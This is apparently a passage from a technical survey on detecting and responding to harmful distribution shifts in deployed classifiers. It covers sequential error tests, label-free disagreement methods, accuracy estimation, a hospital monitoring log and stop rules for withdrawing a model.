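The alarm sounds when Lₜ exceeds U + ε, where U is an upper bound on the error rate for familiar data, Lₜ is a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and ε is the increase that the developer will tolerate. If a classifier mislabels 5% of 1,000 held-out photographs, U might be 7.5%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm would then sound when Lₜ passes 12.5%. If the average error never exceeds the tolerated level, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however long monitoring lasts.

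They tried this on handwritten digits with a tolerance of ten points. Of the alterations they tested, which included motion blur and zigzag lines, only moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, though to a person this is arguably the mildest change. They also added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 pictures, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

The test needs true labels, although they can arrive late. It can also react slowly because it averages over the whole monitoring period. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 images and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 600 images to reach 12.5%, before any allowance for statistical uncertainty. Starting a new test at every step avoids this dilution, but the guarantee then covers only the average time to a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another such method,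 which on average detects larger increases in error sooner.

#### Using fewer labels

Labels are expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guessed by another model. Their estimate of the error rate is:

η · G_unlabelled + ( E_labelled − η · G_labelled )

E is the error rate computed from true labels, and G is the error rate computed from guessed labels. The bracketed term corrects for mistakes in the guesses, so the estimate is right on average even if the guesses are poor. The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the guesses, and the method sets it from earlier data.

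In the main image experiment, CIFAR-10 pictures became gradually noisier, and the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method using only the labelled pictures did so at about step 800, and a method using no labels never did. The combined method therefore needed about 40 fewer labels than the labelled-only method, a modest improvement. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many developers would find too high.

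#### Looking for disagreement

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, try to detect harmful shifts with no new labels at all. If several classifiers fit the training data equally well but give different labels to a new image, the training data do not settle what that image shows. Their test, the Detectron, looks for such classifiers:

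1. Train new classifiers to label the training data correctly but to disagree with the deployed classifier on a new batch of m images. Disagreement on each image has a weight of 1/(m+1), so disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than getting one more training example right.
2. Measure the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagrees, or the uncertainty of their averaged predictions (the entropy version).
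3. Do the same for many batches of familiar images, and raise an alarm if the new result is higher than 95% of theirs.

The table shows the share of shifts that the entropy version detected from 10 and 50 new examples. The tissue slides come from WILDS, and the CIFAR pictures are a newer collection made to resemble the original.

| Test | CIFAR, 10 | CIFAR, 50 | Tissue slides, 10 | Tissue slides, 50 | Heart records, 10 | Heart records, 50 |
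|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on softmax outputs | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| Best earlier test in each column | 33% | 74% | 42% | 89% | 15% | 98% |
| Detectron | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

Detecting a new hospital's slides from ten examples is impressive, but all three of these shifts lowered accuracy, so the table can't show whether the Detectron would also flag harmless ones. The method requires keeping the training data and training new classifiers for each check.

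*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method for monitoring a deployed classifier without using the training data or retraining the classifier. D3M initially trains the classifier with a probability distribution over its last-layer outputs. Once the classifier is deployed, D3M samples from that distribution to measure how often plausible predictions disagree with the usual one.

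One test of D3M used hospital records and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on admissions before 2018 hardly got worse over the following years, and D3M raised few false alarms. A model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 performed worse when older patients were added to the test data, and D3M detected the shift. These results are better evidence that a test can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

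D3M is less reliable on small samples. With 20 heart records, it detected the shift 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points between runs. The comparison with older tests also favours D3M, because D3M used a false-alarm level of 10%, while the figures for the older tests match those Ginsberg and colleagues published at 5%.

A more basic limitation is that classifiers can agree on a wrong answer. In the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, for instance, networks that all relied on colour would probably make the same mistakes.

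Other label-free methods face similar problems. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues point out that guarantees for label-free monitoring depend on calibration assumptions that are hard to check.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

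A developer may want an estimate of the new accuracy as well as an alarm. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a simple method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Write c(x) for the classifier's confidence on image x. ATC chooses a threshold t on familiar validation data so that:

share of familiar images with c(x) < t = error rate on familiar images

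ATC then predicts the error rate on new images as the share whose score c(x) is below t. If a classifier mislabels 5% of familiar photographs, t is set so that 5% of those photographs score below it. If 23% of incoming sketches score below t, ATC predicts 77% accuracy on sketches.

The table compares ATC with averaging the classifier's confidence. Each figure is the average difference, in percentage points, between predicted and true accuracy for a classifier calibrated on familiar data.

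| New images | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ImageNet classes, natural shifts including artistic renditions | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet with noise, blur and other corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Living things, familiar kinds in each class | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds in each class | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new kinds in each class | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classes stay the same but include kinds of object missing from training, such as new breeds in a class of dogs. An estimate that is wrong by 11 to 18 points is too inaccurate for most decisions about whether the system should keep answering, and the developer cannot tell from the unlabelled images that this kind of shift has occurred.

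#### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if assumptions about the shift determine P(Y|X) in the target domain. An invented medical example shows why. Half the patients in the training data are ill, and a shadow appears on the scans of 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The classifier outputs "ill" whenever there is a shadow, so its accuracy on this data is 80%.

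After deployment, the share of scans with a shadow falls from 60% to 36%. There are at least two possible explanations:

- **Covariate shift.** A scan with a shadow still has a 75% chance of coming from an ill patient, and a scan without one still has an 87.5% chance of coming from a healthy patient. Accuracy is 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.
- **A change in class frequencies.** Only 10% of patients are now ill, while shadows remain as common as before within each group. Accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

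The scans look the same in both cases, but accuracy has risen in one and fallen in the other. The hospital cannot work out which has happened from the scans alone. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method, including their own, can work for every kind of shift.

Monitoring inputs can't detect a shift that changes only P(Y|X), as the earlier example of redefined skin lesions showed. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) confirmed this on tabular data by changing the labels but not the inputs. Accuracy collapsed, but detection stayed at its no-shift level.

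*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a general-purpose foundation model as outside evidence, because estimates based only on the monitored model become unreliable when its predictions are biased. This can help if the second model makes different mistakes, but the proof still applies. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), research on estimating performance still mostly relies on strong assumptions about where the change came from.

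### Monitoring in hospitals

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records a medical model's inputs and outputs and, where possible, what happened to the patient. One trial covered 212 patients in an intensive care unit in Bern, where a model called BEACON warns doctors of circulatory or respiratory failure.

Doctors had noticed frequent alarms just after admission. In the records, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, and the alarm rate in that hour was about the same for patients who later deteriorated (16.4%) as for those who remained stable (17.4%). The hospital stopped sending doctors the alarms from that hour.

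The records also showed that BEACON's predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results aged from under two hours to over 22, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Missing recent results therefore made the model less likely to issue a warning, a problem doctors could not see at the bedside. Monitoring the age of the results could catch this without labels.

In another of the trials, a model that predicted whether patients would attend appointments became less accurate during severe weather. An input monitor could easily have missed the change if weather was not among the model's inputs, but attendance records provide true labels within days.

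Monitoring only performance can also miss changes in the inputs. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and found that performance was a poor proxy for such changes. Hospitals can also look directly for the causes of a change in performance. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a system that combines information about the scan with image features and the model's outputs.

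### After an alarm

The shift behind an input monitor's alarm may be harmless, so an alarm is a reason to measure the error rate. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, written by several radiology societies, recommends a similar order, in which a relevant change in the inputs can trigger a new evaluation of performance and steps to protect patients.

**Labelling a sample** is usually the best first step, for the reasons given earlier. However, 100 random images from the invented stream would include only about five sketches. The developer can instead label some flagged and some accepted images separately, then combine the two error rates:

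error = 0.0775 · e_flagged + 0.9225 · e_accepted

If the error rates are 30% and 5%, the overall rate is 6.9%. Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the images that look least like the old ones. They needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images to judge whether a shift was harmful. But those images are chosen for being unusual, so their error rate may exaggerate the harm to the whole stream.

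**Keeping the system running** is reasonable when labels show that the error is still tolerable. The pictures of objects from new angles and the hospital records after 2018 were both real shifts that did little damage. A label-free test that raises no alarm is weaker support, for the reasons given above.

**Flagging more** inputs works if the detector can separate the new errors from the correct answers, as the better scores did on PACS. It is less useful when few inputs have changed. Suppose a lower threshold in the invented example flagged 80% of sketches and 20% of photographs. It would flag ten more sketches, but also about 142 more photographs. If an error is ten times as bad as a flag, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if the classifier mislabels more than 10% of the extra flagged images.

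Adapting or retraining makes more sense when the shift is lasting. The strongest evidence is OpenCLIP's large gain on Terra Incognita's wildlife pictures when training included the target locations. A smaller adjustment is changing the classifier's decision threshold using past data from the new site. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* points out that this assumes the data remain representative of future patients, so another change of scanner could undo the benefit.

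**Withdrawing the system** is right when letting it answer is worse than sending every input to a person, as in the Terra Incognita example with a low penalty for flags. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends assigning responsibility for monitoring and agreeing on "stop rules", because models may otherwise stay in use while their performance declines unnoticed. The case for stop rules rests more on this risk than on experiments comparing hospitals with and without them.

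A developer can use the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas as a stop rule by replacing U + ε with a fixed limit. If an error is ten times as bad as a flag, the developer could withdraw the system once the lower bound on its error rate passes 10%. Nguyen and colleagues also mention shadow deployment, in which a model runs in the background without affecting decisions. A withdrawn classifier could run this way while people label the inputs, and the developer could use the resulting data to retrain it and decide whether to bring it back.
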